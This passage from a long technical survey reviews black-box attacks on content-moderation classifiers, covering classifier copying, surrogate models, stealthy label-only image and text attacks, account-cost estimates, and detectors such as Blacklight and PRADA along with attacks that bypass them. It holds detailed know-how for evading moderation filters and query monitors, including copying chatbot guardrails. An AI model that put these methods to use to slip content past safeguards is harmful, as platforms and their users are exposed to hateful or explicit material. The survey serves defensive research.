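|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | RoBERTa | 95.5% | 99.2% | 47.1% |
| Perspective | BERT | 95.0% | 100% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI moderation | RoBERTa | 93.6% | 95.6% | 32.7% |
| OpenAI moderation | BERT | 93.3% | 100% | 25.4% |
| TweetHate | RoBERTa | 95.5% | 96.6% | 49.6% |
| TweetHate | BERT | 93.3% | 98.3% | 20.8% |

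Every copy agreed with its target more than 93% of the time, yet at least half of the texts that the attacker prepared on each copy failed against the target. This agreement rate, or fidelity, was also a poor predictor of how the copies differed in attack success. The two copies of TweetHate were about 2 percentage points apart in fidelity, but one produced more than twice as many successful attacks as the other. The more successful copy was a RoBERTa model, like TweetHate itself.

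Access to the copies' internals raised the success rate against the target by 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points, much less than the results of He and colleagues might suggest. But the base attack was different, and TextFooler already does well without such access.

The copies' fidelity figures are probably inflated. The training and test texts came from the same six LLMs and the same few prompts, each repeated several times, so many test texts must have resembled texts the copies had already seen. Agreement on comments by real users could be lower. Becker and colleagues also noticed that the original study had no separate validation set, so its training settings may have suited the test texts unusually well. Their own copies still reached 92% to 95% fidelity on both the original texts and newly generated ones, with OpenAI's newer moderation model replacing the old one.

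Shen and colleagues count one query to the target for each text crafted on the copy, compared with an average of 329 for a direct TextFooler attack on Perspective. Their count excludes the 7,282 queries used to train and test the copy, about half of which contained hateful text. The direct attack succeeded 96.6% of the time, or once per 341 queries, while texts crafted on the copy succeeded 47.1% of the time. On those figures, the copy needs fewer total queries for the same number of successes only after about 46 attempted texts, of which about 22 would succeed. Copying the classifier could therefore save many queries in a campaign with hundreds of texts, but it would save none for someone who wants to post one insult.

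Where the attacker makes the copy matters as much as its size. At Perspective's free limit of one request a second, 7,282 queries take about two hours and lead to no account strikes. Posting more than 3,000 hateful texts to a social network to see which ones it removes would probably get the attacker banned long before the copy was ready.

An attacker can also use a worse copy, trained on fewer answers. With only 100 answers from TweetHate, the transfer rate was 23.3%, compared with 49.6% for the full set. Since a model can't learn much about one classifier from 100 answers, some of that success may come from weaknesses that hate-speech classifiers share. The study didn't include a surrogate trained without any of TweetHate's answers, which would have shown how much. Becker and colleagues found that copies made from few answers were much less effective against OpenAI's newer model than against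 the other two targets.

The transferred texts may also have lost more of their meaning. Against Perspective, TextFooler changed 18.9% of the words when it worked on the RoBERTa copy and 11.9% when it attacked directly. Human raters found that 73.3% of the direct attack's successes stayed as hateful as the originals. They didn't assess the transferred texts, but if the same share stayed as hateful, the 47.1% success rate would fall to 35%.

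Wang and colleagues needed fewer queries to copy a toxicity classifier trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Their copy reached 85% accuracy with 1,000 queries. At an assumed price of one cent per query or human label, the copy cost $10, while labeling the original's training data cost more than $1,000. When the queries came from a different collection, a comparable copy cost about $50. Accuracy is a weak measure here, because a classifier that allowed everything would be right about 90% of the time on a random sample of the Wikipedia comments. The researchers did not test whether attacks transferred from their copy.

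Commercial chatbots face the same problem. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reported copying the guardrails of three of them for under $85, with more than 92% rule agreement.

A classifier may still be vulnerable to other attacks even if few attacks transfer to it. In 2024, for example, Hayase and colleagues evaded OpenAI's moderation endpoint nearly every time.

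### Surrogates that need no copying

An attacker can skip extraction by training a surrogate on public data. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) attacked Perspective this way, training their own toxicity classifier on 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had released for a competition. Because they had access to this classifier's internals, they could use an existing program, HotFlip, to find the single-character changes that would lower its score most. They then made the attack 19 to 39 times faster by training a second network to imitate HotFlip.

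The researchers altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier scored them below 0.5, which took an average of five character changes per comment. They submitted the comments to Perspective only after making these changes. The average Perspective score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and Perspective no longer classified 42% of the comments as toxic.

That 42% includes comments that Perspective rated "uncertain", with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, as well as those it rated non-toxic. A site that blocked everything from 0.5 upwards would have caught some of them. The figure can't be compared directly with the 38% to 47% that Shen and colleagues achieved with copies of Perspective, because they counted a success only when the score fell below 0.356. Gil and colleagues did show that an attack can transfer to a commercial classifier without any queries during its preparation. Readers labelled 87.6%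 of a sample of altered comments as toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered toxic ones, although the sample came from a slightly different version of the attack.

Public training data is less useful when the target enforces a different rule. Furniturewala and Zubiaga prepared attacks on four BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and tried them on Llama Guard 2, Meta's LLM moderator. On comments from Jigsaw's data, only 1.8% to 3.1% of the attacks transferred. This low rate doesn't show that Llama Guard 2 resisted the attacks, because an attack counted as transferred only if the model had classified the original correctly, and it recognised only about 6.5% of the unaltered toxic comments. Its rules don't cover ordinary rudeness. On statements about demographic groups, which its hate rule does cover, 8% to 15% of attacks transferred overall, and 31% to 42% of the attacks on toxic statements succeeded.

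Newer surrogates, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, need only the platform's written rules, not labelled comments. Karg's *Would it stay up?* offers a public web page built on another such model, Zentropi's CoPE. Visitors can enter a statement and see how the model would apply 29 versions of nine platforms' hate-speech rules, dating back to 2022.

Such a tool has legitimate uses, such as showing how a change of wording affects what a rule forbids. Its weakness as a surrogate for attacks is that it reproduces the rule rather than the filter. Karg warns that the verdicts are a model's reading of the text and do not show what platforms remove. Some readings are doubtful even as interpretations. Under several versions of Snapchat's broadly worded rule, the model would remove statements that merely criticise immigration policy, in one case with 79% confidence.

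Nobody appears to have measured how often CoPE agrees with platforms' decisions, or whether text written to satisfy it also passes their filters. A platform's own classifier may have learned from years of reviewers' decisions and may use thresholds that the written rules don't mention. Testing a comment on the public model can show how a rule might apply, but only posting it shows what the platform will do.

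## Image filters that only block or allow: the cost of being caught

Label-only attacks use a filter's block-or-allow decisions, without scores or a copy of the classifier. Most research on them uses images, because an image can change in tiny steps from one that a filter allows into one that it blocks.

### Following the boundary

Lowd and Meek's spammer already relied only on the filter's verdicts, but attacked only linear filters. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack on large neural networks that classify ordinary photographs. The paper also tested the attack on two commercial Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities respectively.

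The attacker starts from a picture that the filter allows, such as random noise, and gradually makes it look like a forbidden one. In each round, the attacker first shifts the picture in a random direction that keeps it equally far from the forbidden picture, then submits it. If the filter allows it, the attacker moves it slightly closer to the forbidden picture and submits it again. The attacker undoes any step that the filter blocks. After enough rounds, the picture looks almost identical to the forbidden one but is still just on the allowed side of the filter's boundary.

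This method leads to many blocked attempts. A smooth boundary is nearly flat up close, so a small random step along it is about as likely to end on the blocked side as on the allowed side. Brendel and colleagues used this to set the step size. If the filter allows far fewer than half of the random steps, they are too large for the boundary to be nearly flat over that distance, and the attacker shortens them. If it allows about half or more, the attacker lengthens them to make faster progress.

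*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later attacks needed far fewer. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump test many random directions around the boundary and combine the verdicts to estimate the best direction. OPT measures the distance to the boundary in each random direction, which takes several queries per direction. RayS reverses the changes in one rectangle of the picture at a time, without estimating a best direction, and keeps a reversal if it brings the boundary closer.

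Debenedetti and colleagues counted how many of these queries a filter would flag. They attacked a classifier trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Most ImageNet categories are harmless, so they treated a query as flagged whenever the classifier still gave the picture its original label. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a change of a fixed size. In the first four rows, size means the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, and in the last two it means the largest change to any single number in the picture.

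| Attack | Measure of change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Straight-line distance | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Straight-line distance | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Straight-line distance | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Straight-line distance | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest single change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest single change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

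At least half of every attack's queries were flagged, but this share can mislead because attacks use different numbers of queries. RayS had a higher share flagged than HopSkipJump on the same measure of change, but an attacker using it would collect only about a seventh as many flags.

### Eggs and floors

Researchers had compared label-only attacks by their total queries, which makes sense if every query costs the same. On a platform that punishes violations, a blocked picture costs the attacker much more than an allowed one. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore proposed this measure:

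cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the base cost of each, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the penalty for each of those. The base cost covers things such as upload time and limits on how often an account may post.

The formula changes which search is best. Suppose 100 small steps lead from an altered picture that the filter allows to the original, which it blocks, and the filter starts blocking at step 64. The attacker wants to find step 63, the allowed picture closest to the original. Binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining interval each time, might test steps 50, 75, 62, 68, 65, 63 and 64. The filter would block four of these seven.

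Debenedetti and colleagues compare this task to a puzzle about dropping eggs from a building. An egg survives a drop from any floor up to a certain one and breaks if dropped from any floor above it. Someone with only one egg can find the highest safe floor only by starting at the bottom and going up one floor at a time. In an attack, each floor is a step towards the forbidden picture, and a broken egg is a flagged query. An attacker who tests the steps in order gets 63 allowed pictures and one flag.

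The search can be much shorter if the attacker accepts two flagged queries. The attacker tests every tenth step until the filter blocks step 70, then tests each step from 61 until the filter blocks step 64. This takes 11 queries, two of them flagged. The next table compares the three searches for any 100-step line, with a base cost of 1.

| Search | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost if the penalty is 10 | Cost if the penalty is 1,000 |
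|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | about 7 | 3.5 on average | 42 | 3,507 |
| Two-stage | at most about 20 | 2 | 40 | 2,020 |
| Step by step | at most 100 | 1 | 110 | 1,100 |

On these figures, binary search has the lowest total for penalties below about 9, the two-stage search for penalties from about 9 to 80, and the step-by-step search for penalties above 80. The comparison slightly favors binary search, because the totals for the other two are worst cases and would be about half as large on average.

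Many attacks divide the line into about 1,000 steps, so a step-by-step search can take about 1,000 queries. A two-stage search takes up to about 63 queries and a three-stage search about 30. In general, for a search that allows k flagged queries, the total number of queries grows roughly as the kth root of the number of steps.

Slower searches have the advantage because they gain more information per flag. Finding one of 100 equally likely positions takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. Binary search uses 3.5 flagged queries to get them, or about two bits per flag, while the step-by-step search gets all 6.6 from a single flag.

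An attacker can't reduce flags this way during the random steps of the Boundary Attack. Each step tests a new direction, and without knowing the shape of the boundary in advance, the attacker can't choose directions that the filter is less likely to block. An attack can therefore reduce flags only on the queries that measure distances. These made up 98% of OPT's queries and 64% of RayS's, but only 7% of HopSkipJump's when it minimised straight-line distance.

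### Fewer flags, more queries

Debenedetti and colleagues built "stealthy" versions of four attacks by replacing binary search with step-by-step search. They tested these versions on the ImageNet classifier, a classifier that separated dogs from everything else, and a public detector of sexual images, using 500 pictures for each. The stealthy versions reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3.

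The largest reduction was for OPT, from 4,975 flagged queries to 686. But OPT was inefficient to begin with, and unmodified HopSkipJump needed only 953, so the improvement on the best existing method was a factor of 1.4. In theory, OPT's way of estimating directions should reduce flagged queries by a factor that grows with the square of the number of values in the picture. For an ordinary photograph, that factor would be in the billions. The proof describes how the counts grow under idealised conditions, so the measured result is a better guide to what an attacker would gain.

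The stealthy version of RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer than the original, but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. Some of the improvement came from stopping searches early. The attacker only needs to know that a new direction is better than the last, and so can end a search once the distance has fallen by 10%, often before the filter has blocked anything. A two-stage version with early stopping needed 1.8 times fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged ones than the original, so an attacker would prefer it even if flagged queries carried no penalty.

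The stealthy version of HopSkipJump made a much worse trade-off. It reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but took hundreds of times as many queries in total, and up to 1,420 times as many in one test. On ImageNet, the reported ratios imply about 340 fewer flags and 1.1 million more queries per picture. This benefits the attacker only if a flag is at least 3,300 times as bad for them as an ordinary query.

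### A commercial nudity detector

Few researchers had tried label-only attacks on commercial systems, and because of the cost, those few used only three to five pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues tested RayS and its stealthy version on 200 pictures against an unnamed commercial detector of nudity and other adult content. The detector rated each picture from 1 ("highly unlikely") to 5 ("highly likely"), and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. To avoid compiling a new collection of explicit images, they used ImageNet pictures that the public detector had rated as sexual.

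| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 53 |
| Stealthy RayS | 311 | 79 | 232 |

By these query counts, half of the pictures had a version that passed the filter with no pixel value changed by more than 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. That is four times the change allowed in the ImageNet tests. Debenedetti and colleagues said the distortion was noticeable but the pictures were still plainly explicit. They did not check this with viewers, although it is easier to judge whether a distorted photograph still shows nudity than whether a reworded insult still hurts.

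The detector was harder to fool than the research models, probably because it accepted only ordinary image files. These files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker can't measure an improvement smaller than one unit, and the search stalls earlier. The same limit shortens a step-by-step search to at most 255 steps, which may be why the stealthy attack needed only 38% more queries in total (the paper's text gives 21%, which doesn't match its counts).

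The API charged the same for every query and imposed no penalty for flagged pictures, so the ordinary attack was cheaper, at 225 queries against 311 for the stealthy version. The stealthy version saves 93 flags but needs 86 more queries, so it becomes cheaper once the penalty for a flag is about as large as the base cost of a query. Unlike the conclusion about HopSkipJump, this one hardly depends on the exact penalty.

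### What does a flag cost?

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated a realistic penalty from the rules that Meta and Twitter published in 2023. Meta restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users upload 1,000 photographs to an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guessed meant five to ten. They concluded that being flagged once is as bad for an attacker as making 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary queries. The stealthy HopSkipJump breaks even at 3,300, which is within that range, so we can't tell from these rules whether it would be worth using.

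If an attacker abandoned each account at its seventh violation, evading the nudity detector would take 12 accounts per picture with the stealthy attack and 25 with the original. A patient attacker might need fewer, since the seventh violation brought only a one-day restriction. Both figures assume that the platform responds to every upload as promptly and consistently as the API did, and that it doesn't notice a long series of nearly identical pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues did not include monitoring for such series in their analysis.

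Even 12 accounts is a lot for a casual user to use up on one visibly distorted picture. It might be acceptable to someone who buys accounts in bulk and wants to run an advertisement many times. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that defenders could judge a filter by the same count, the number of flagged queries an attacker needs before succeeding.

### Charging for both kinds of query

An attack can become impractical if it gives almost no weight to unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) estimates that the stealthy HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X (formerly Twitter), the flagged queries would use up 10 accounts at ten violations per account, and the unflagged ones would need about 400 accounts at 2,400 posts a day each.

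The second number is probably too high, because the attacker doesn't have to open a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit. The same 10 accounts could send a million posts in about six weeks. The ImageNet results in the earlier study also imply closer to 190,000 unflagged queries per 100 flags, or about 80 accounts. Even then, unflagged posts would use up more accounts than flagged ones.

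Salmani and colleagues adapted both parts of an attack to the ratio between the two costs. To measure distances, the attacker divides the line according to that ratio instead of in half. If a flagged query costs ten times as much as an unflagged one, the first test on a 100-step line is at step 10, where the chance of a flag is only about 10%. If the filter allows it, 90 steps remain and the next test is at step 19. If the filter blocks it, the same search continues within the first ten steps. The method becomes binary search when the costs are equal and the step-by-step search when a flag is infinitely expensive. At a ratio of 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as this method.

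They also found a way to trigger fewer flags when testing random directions, which the earlier study had described as hard. The attacker moves slightly back from the boundary into the allowed region and tests directions from there, so the filter blocks fewer of them. Because flags are rarer, each one gives more information about where the boundary lies, and the attacker gives it more weight in the calculation.

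The benefit of adapting an attack depends strongly on how much more a flag costs than an ordinary query. On one classifier, adapting HopSkipJump reduced the size of its changes within a fixed budget only from 2.24 to 2.13 when a flag cost twice as much, but from 23.7 to 12.3 when it cost 1,000 times as much. The published version, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (2026), describes the gains more cautiously, as changes up to 40% smaller in some settings. The adapted attacks also beat the stealthy HopSkipJump when only flags counted. These results all come from general image classifiers with invented costs, so the test on the commercial detector remains more realistic, even though it used an older attack.

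### Text has no halfway point

The cost formula applies to comments as well as pictures, but the searches are harder to adapt because words can't change in tiny steps. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) gives this as the reason attacks on image classifiers don't transfer directly to text, and names toxic-content detection as a setting where attackers see only verdicts. Salmani and colleagues expected the same difficulty in adapting their method to language models.

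Text instead offers combinations of words. A 12-word comment with five possible replacements for each word has 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, versions. An attacker can still test a short sequence of versions. Suppose a filter allows a version with six words replaced. The attacker can restore the original words one at a time, moving back toward the blocked comment, and stop at the first block with only one query flagged. But six words can be restored in 720 orders, and different orders can end at different versions, some much closer to the original meaning than others.

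In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to search these combinations with few queries. Their program replaces random words with synonyms until the classifier's decision changes, then restores as many original words as it can. It then repeatedly swaps one of the changed words for another synonym. It checks each new version for meaning, grammar and fluency on the attacker's own computer and submits only the more promising ones. It also records which positions keep appearing in successful versions and favours changes there. Earlier methods usually settled one word before moving on to the next, which could rule out a better combination.

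The researchers tested the program on review and news classifiers, not moderation classifiers. The table shows the results against BERT for the smallest and largest query budgets.

| Texts | Average length | Queries allowed | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 words | 50 / 150 | 90.7% / 94.6% | 14.0% / 12.1% |
| News articles | 43 words | 100 / 300 | 78.0% / 87.7% | 14.3% / 12.7% |
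| Yelp reviews | 152 words | 200 / 600 | 97.1% / 99.6% | 8.2% / 6.6% |
| Long film reviews | 215 words | 400 / 1,000 | 87.3% / 93.3% | 4.2% / 3.7% |

The four older label-only attacks in the comparison had the same high success rates as the new method, because all five began with the same random replacements. The new method improved on them by changing less of the text. With 50 queries, it changed 14.0% of the words in a short review, compared with 21.6% for the best older attack. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 71.7% of short reviews with the same budget but had to change about a fifth of the words.

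Ten volunteers then labelled 50 altered reviews of each length, made with intermediate budgets of 100 and 700 queries. They gave the correct label to 90.6% of the long reviews but only 70.4% of the short ones. Multiplying these figures by the success rates at those budgets gives adjusted success rates of 80% for long reviews and 66% for short ones. Guo and colleagues did not report how well the volunteers labelled unaltered reviews, so the adjustment may be too large. Most insults are closer in length to the short reviews, so the lower figure is the better guide to moderation.

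Studies that use the same number of queries can still report very different success rates. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, also attacked BERT classifiers of short film reviews with 100 queries. An older method called LeapAttack succeeded 37.6% of the time in their tests but 93.6% in those of Guo and colleagues. The main reason is probably that the attacker could rewrite more of each review in Guo and colleagues' tests, since LeapAttack changed 17% of the words there and about 5% in *PivotAttack*.

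Neither study counted flagged queries, and counting them might change which attack looks best. Liang and colleagues criticise methods that start from a heavily altered text for wasting queries. Their own attack starts from the original and succeeded 47.5% of the time on the same reviews, more often than any of the seven older methods they tested. To find the words the verdict depends on, it keeps a few words fixed, disrupts the others at random and looks for the fixed set that most reliably leaves the verdict unchanged. Against a moderation filter, the unchanged verdict would be "block", so many of these test comments would be flagged. Under Meta's 2023 rules, the seventh flagged comment would have led to a one-day restriction, long before the attacker had used 100 queries.

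## Blacklight: spotting an attack from its pattern of queries

The stealthy image attacks collect fewer penalties by sending more pictures that the filter allows, but most of those pictures are tiny variations on one another. Ordinary users rarely upload hundreds of nearly identical pictures, so a service that stores earlier queries can look for signs of an attack even if it can't tell whether any single picture is an adversarial example. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced this approach, called stateful detection.

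### Counting accounts

Their detector keeps a record of each customer's recent pictures. A neural network reduces every picture to a list of 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar lists even if someone has rotated or brightened one of them. When a new picture arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar ones from the same account and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account.

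A banned attacker can open another account, so Chen and colleagues measured the defence by how many accounts an attack used up. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs. The Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries and 288 accounts. NES, which averages the effects of many small random changes to find a useful direction, took 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts. Both come to about 51 queries per account, and the detector can't react any sooner because it needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. Both attacks still succeeded every time, though they needed many accounts to do so. When the researchers disguised the queries to fool their own detector, their best attempt succeeded 76% of the time and used 97 accounts.

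An attacker could avoid bans by waiting for the service to delete its records. If the service kept them for 100 hours, waiting 97 times would take more than a year. Storing the records would cost at most $0.14 per customer a month at the Google prices of the time, even for a customer who sent 1,800 pictures a minute.

Honest customers risk losing their accounts to false alarms. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if they were submitted in random order, and said that a real service might need a lower rate. Real customers don't upload pictures in random order, so a photographer who uploads 60 shots of the same bird would look much more like an attacker than the test suggests.

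### Fingerprints from every account

Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, showed how little such bans achieve when accounts are cheap. In one example, an attacker who switched accounts after each ban got 322 of 328 queries answered and completed the attack. Their own system, Blacklight, ignores accounts and compares each query with those of all users. The older detector would be too slow for this, since comparing one picture with a million others took it 12 seconds. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead:

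1. It sorts each colour value in the picture into bands 50 units wide, so that values such as 103 and 104 usually count as the same. It first adds a secret random number to each value, which hides from outsiders where the bands begin.
2. It lays the values out in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbours. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It turns each run into a hash, a code that changes completely if any value in the run changes band.
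4. It keeps the 50 highest codes as the picture's fingerprint.
5. It looks for these codes in the stored fingerprints. If more than 25 of them match a single earlier picture, Blacklight rejects the query without giving a score or a verdict.

A value that moves into another band affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so it changes an average of only a third of one code in the fingerprint. An attacker has to alter values all over the picture to avoid a match, and learns less about the picture they want to get through from the classifier's answers about such different ones.

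Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image datasets. The table shows four of these attacks on ImageNet, each limited to 100,000 queries.

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight | Queries answered before first rejection | Share of queries rejected | Success with Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (with scores) | 99% | 11,201 | 2 | 99.4% | 0% |
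| Boundary Attack | 74% | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% | 0% |
| SurFree | 100% | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% | 0% |

No attack succeeded on the other datasets either, although Blacklight rejected only about 64% of the Boundary Attack's queries on the smaller images. The share of queries rejected matters more than how early the first rejection comes, because an attacker can ignore a rejection and keep sending queries.

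Blacklight did worse when the attacker could distort the picture more. At four times the usual distortion limit, it detected only 40% of HopSkipJump attacks on CIFAR-10. Distortion that large is easy to see, which would defeat the purpose of many image attacks, but someone trying to get a nude picture past a filter might accept it.

A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB. At 300 million pictures a day, the figure Li, Shan and colleagues give for Facebook, that comes to 600 GB a day. Checking each query added 4 to 8 milliseconds to the 50 milliseconds the CIFAR-10 classifier needed. Blacklight has to delete its stored fingerprints from time to time, so an attacker could wait after each rejection until the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest attack would have taken about three years.

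### People who edit and repost

Blacklight mistakenly rejected 0.37% of a million ordinary ImageNet pictures. On Flickr photographs, the rate also averaged 0.37% but varied with the subject, from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". On frames from videos of celebrities, the rate was 1.74%.

At 300 million pictures a day, a rate of 0.37% would mean 1.1 million mistaken rejections. The real number would probably be higher, because each picture would be compared with far more stored fingerprints than in the test. For an API customer, a rejection means one missing answer, which is much milder than a ban. On a social network, it could block a post or delay it until a human reviews it.

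The Flickr and video tests also left out exact copies, which made up about 1.3% of the Flickr pictures. People often repost the same meme, but a service can safely repeat its earlier verdict on an exact copy because an attacker learns nothing new from it. Near copies, such as cropped news photographs and memes with a new caption, are harder to handle.

Near-identical posts also include corrected ones. Suppose a site removes a 200-word restaurant review because of one insult, and its author deletes the insult and posts the review again. The new version complies with the rules, but a detector like Blacklight would probably reject it because it is almost identical to the old one. The site could let each account make a few corrections, but an attacker with 100 accounts and three corrections on each would then have 300 queries.

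Li, Shan and colleagues adapted Blacklight to text by replacing each word with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On film reviews, it stopped TextBugger, TextFooler and a label-only attack, rejecting more than 99.7% of their queries. It mistakenly rejected 0.49% of ordinary reviews. These results are little evidence of how it would perform on short comments, which many people write independently. Thousands of people write "Happy birthday!" every day, so a detector that compared everyone's comments would have to make an exception for them, and an attacker with a short insult might also benefit from that exception.

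### The 2023 attacks and the replies

Li, Shan and colleagues warned that Blacklight would miss any attack that didn't need highly similar queries. A year later, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, adapted six existing attacks to avoid sending queries similar enough to be detected. Their method, OARS, uses rejections as feedback, because each one shows that the detector found a query too similar to an earlier one.

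The tests covered three detectors that reject queries: Blacklight, PIHA (which also compares image fingerprints) and one designed for malware. On every collection, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, adapting NES raised its success rate from 0% to 100%. Label-only attacks varied more, with SurFree reaching 93%, HopSkipJump 50% and the Boundary Attack 38%. Blacklight therefore still gave some protection against attackers who couldn't see scores, if they used HopSkipJump or the Boundary Attack.

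With a stricter similarity threshold, every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and Blacklight's mistaken rejections rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary pictures. The older, account-based detector had also become much less useful because newer attacks needed fewer queries, and SurFree, for example, could finish with three accounts.

Feng and colleagues estimated that avoiding the detectors would cost an attacker at most about $18 more per picture. That estimate uses the prices of commercial APIs, which charge the same for every query. If a platform counted each rejection as a violation, the penalties would make the search much harder, but honest users would receive the same penalty for each mistaken rejection.

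In a preliminary test on 100 film reviews, Blacklight cut TextFooler's success rate from 100% to 0%, but an adapted attack raised it to 78%. The adapted attack changed 20% of the words on average, enough to alter the meaning of many texts, so readers would probably count fewer than 78% as successful evasions.

Defenders responded with better measures of similarity. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection for a broad class of these systems and links detection to false alarms, so a service can't keep tightening its threshold without flagging more ordinary queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes a detector that links each query to the earlier ones it resembles and examines the whole sequence. The detector first excludes most ordinary queries with simple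 statistics, then uses a neural network to remove remaining false alarms. It withstood six attacks and their adapted versions better than Blacklight and PIHA did.

The strongest reported result is in *AdvQDet* (2024), whose detector caught six OARS attacks within an average of three queries and reduced their success rate to 0%. The same attacks succeeded 37% to 100% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA. OARS attacks adapt to the detector they are used against, so this was a harder test than those Blacklight had originally passed. But Blacklight had also stopped most of the attacks its own designers devised before another group defeated it, so an attack by outsiders would be a better test of AdvQDet.

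In its review of existing defences, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that some known label-only attacks can bypass Blacklight, and that both Blacklight and the 2019 detector could flag a series of stills from a security camera as an attack. A business that submits such stills would need an exemption, and the service would have to prevent attackers from obtaining one.

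### Attacks that arrive finished

None of these detectors can catch an attack prepared on a surrogate. The near-identical versions stay on the attacker's computer, so the service receives only the final one and has no earlier versions to compare it with. Gil and colleagues needed only one query to Perspective for each comment they had altered using their own classifier. Detectors that look for near-identical queries are also unlikely to catch someone extracting a surrogate, because varied queries are more useful for training it than repetitive ones.

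Both Chen and colleagues and Li, Shan and colleagues suggested adding ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made on several other models. In the 2019 tests, this cut the success rate of transferred attacks that aimed for any wrong label from 59–74% to 14–16%. The retrained classifier got 14.6% of even unaltered pictures wrong, so the attacks added very few errors. The original classifier had got only 7.8% of unaltered pictures wrong, so honest users would have faced almost twice as many mistakes with the retrained one.

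### PRADA and the shape of ordinary traffic

A service can also try to detect the copying itself. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues proposed in *PRADA* (2018) measuring how far each of a customer's queries is from the earlier ones and checking whether the distances form a bell curve. Suppose the distances between a customer's ordinary pictures cluster around 6. Someone who alternates new pictures with slightly altered old ones will also produce a cluster near 1, so the curve will have two peaks.

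Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected all earlier extraction attacks with no false positives. Those attacks didn't include KnockoffNets, which sends natural pictures from an unrelated collection. *D-ADD* (2025) shows that PRADA misses KnockoffNets because the distances between such pictures look ordinary. PRADA also monitors each account separately. When Li, Shan and colleagues tried it against evasion attacks, it took more than 110 queries to react, and attackers who switched accounts succeeded as often as with no defence.

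The test found no false positives, but that result depends on which customers it included. A shop that submits both product photographs and scanned receipts could produce two peaks without copying anything, and might have to explain its business to get its account back.

### Rounded and altered scores

A simpler defence is to give less precise answers. If a service rounds its scores to one decimal, an attacker can't see a change that lowers a comment's score from 0.94 to 0.87, because both appear as 0.9. Each answer carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, instead of 6.7 with two decimals. This slows a word-by-word search, but the attacker can combine several changes until the rounded score moves.

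Rounding should do even less against extraction. Krishna and colleagues' copies stayed almost as accurate when the service returned labels without scores, and a rounded score reveals more than a label does. Rounding also gives customers less control. A site that wants to block comments scoring 0.80 or higher could no longer distinguish 0.76 from 0.84.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen et al., 2022) describes a defence that alters the classifier's scores to send the attacker's search in the wrong direction. Under an attack with 2,500 queries per picture, the defended CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled 80.6% of pictures correctly, compared with 67.4% for the best earlier defence. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall.

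This defence works only against attackers who rely on scores, because it leaves the verdicts unchanged. It also distorts the small score differences that honest customers need to compare similar posts, so it can mislead a moderator who sorts comments by score or a writer who checks whether a second draft is milder than the first.

Altering scores is a weak defence against copying for the same reason. *D-ADD* notes that an attacker can ignore the probabilities and keep only the top label. The service can prevent this by adding enough noise to change some labels too, but in He and colleagues' tests, that much noise harmed customers more than it harmed the copies.

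### Watermarks and the 2026 benchmark

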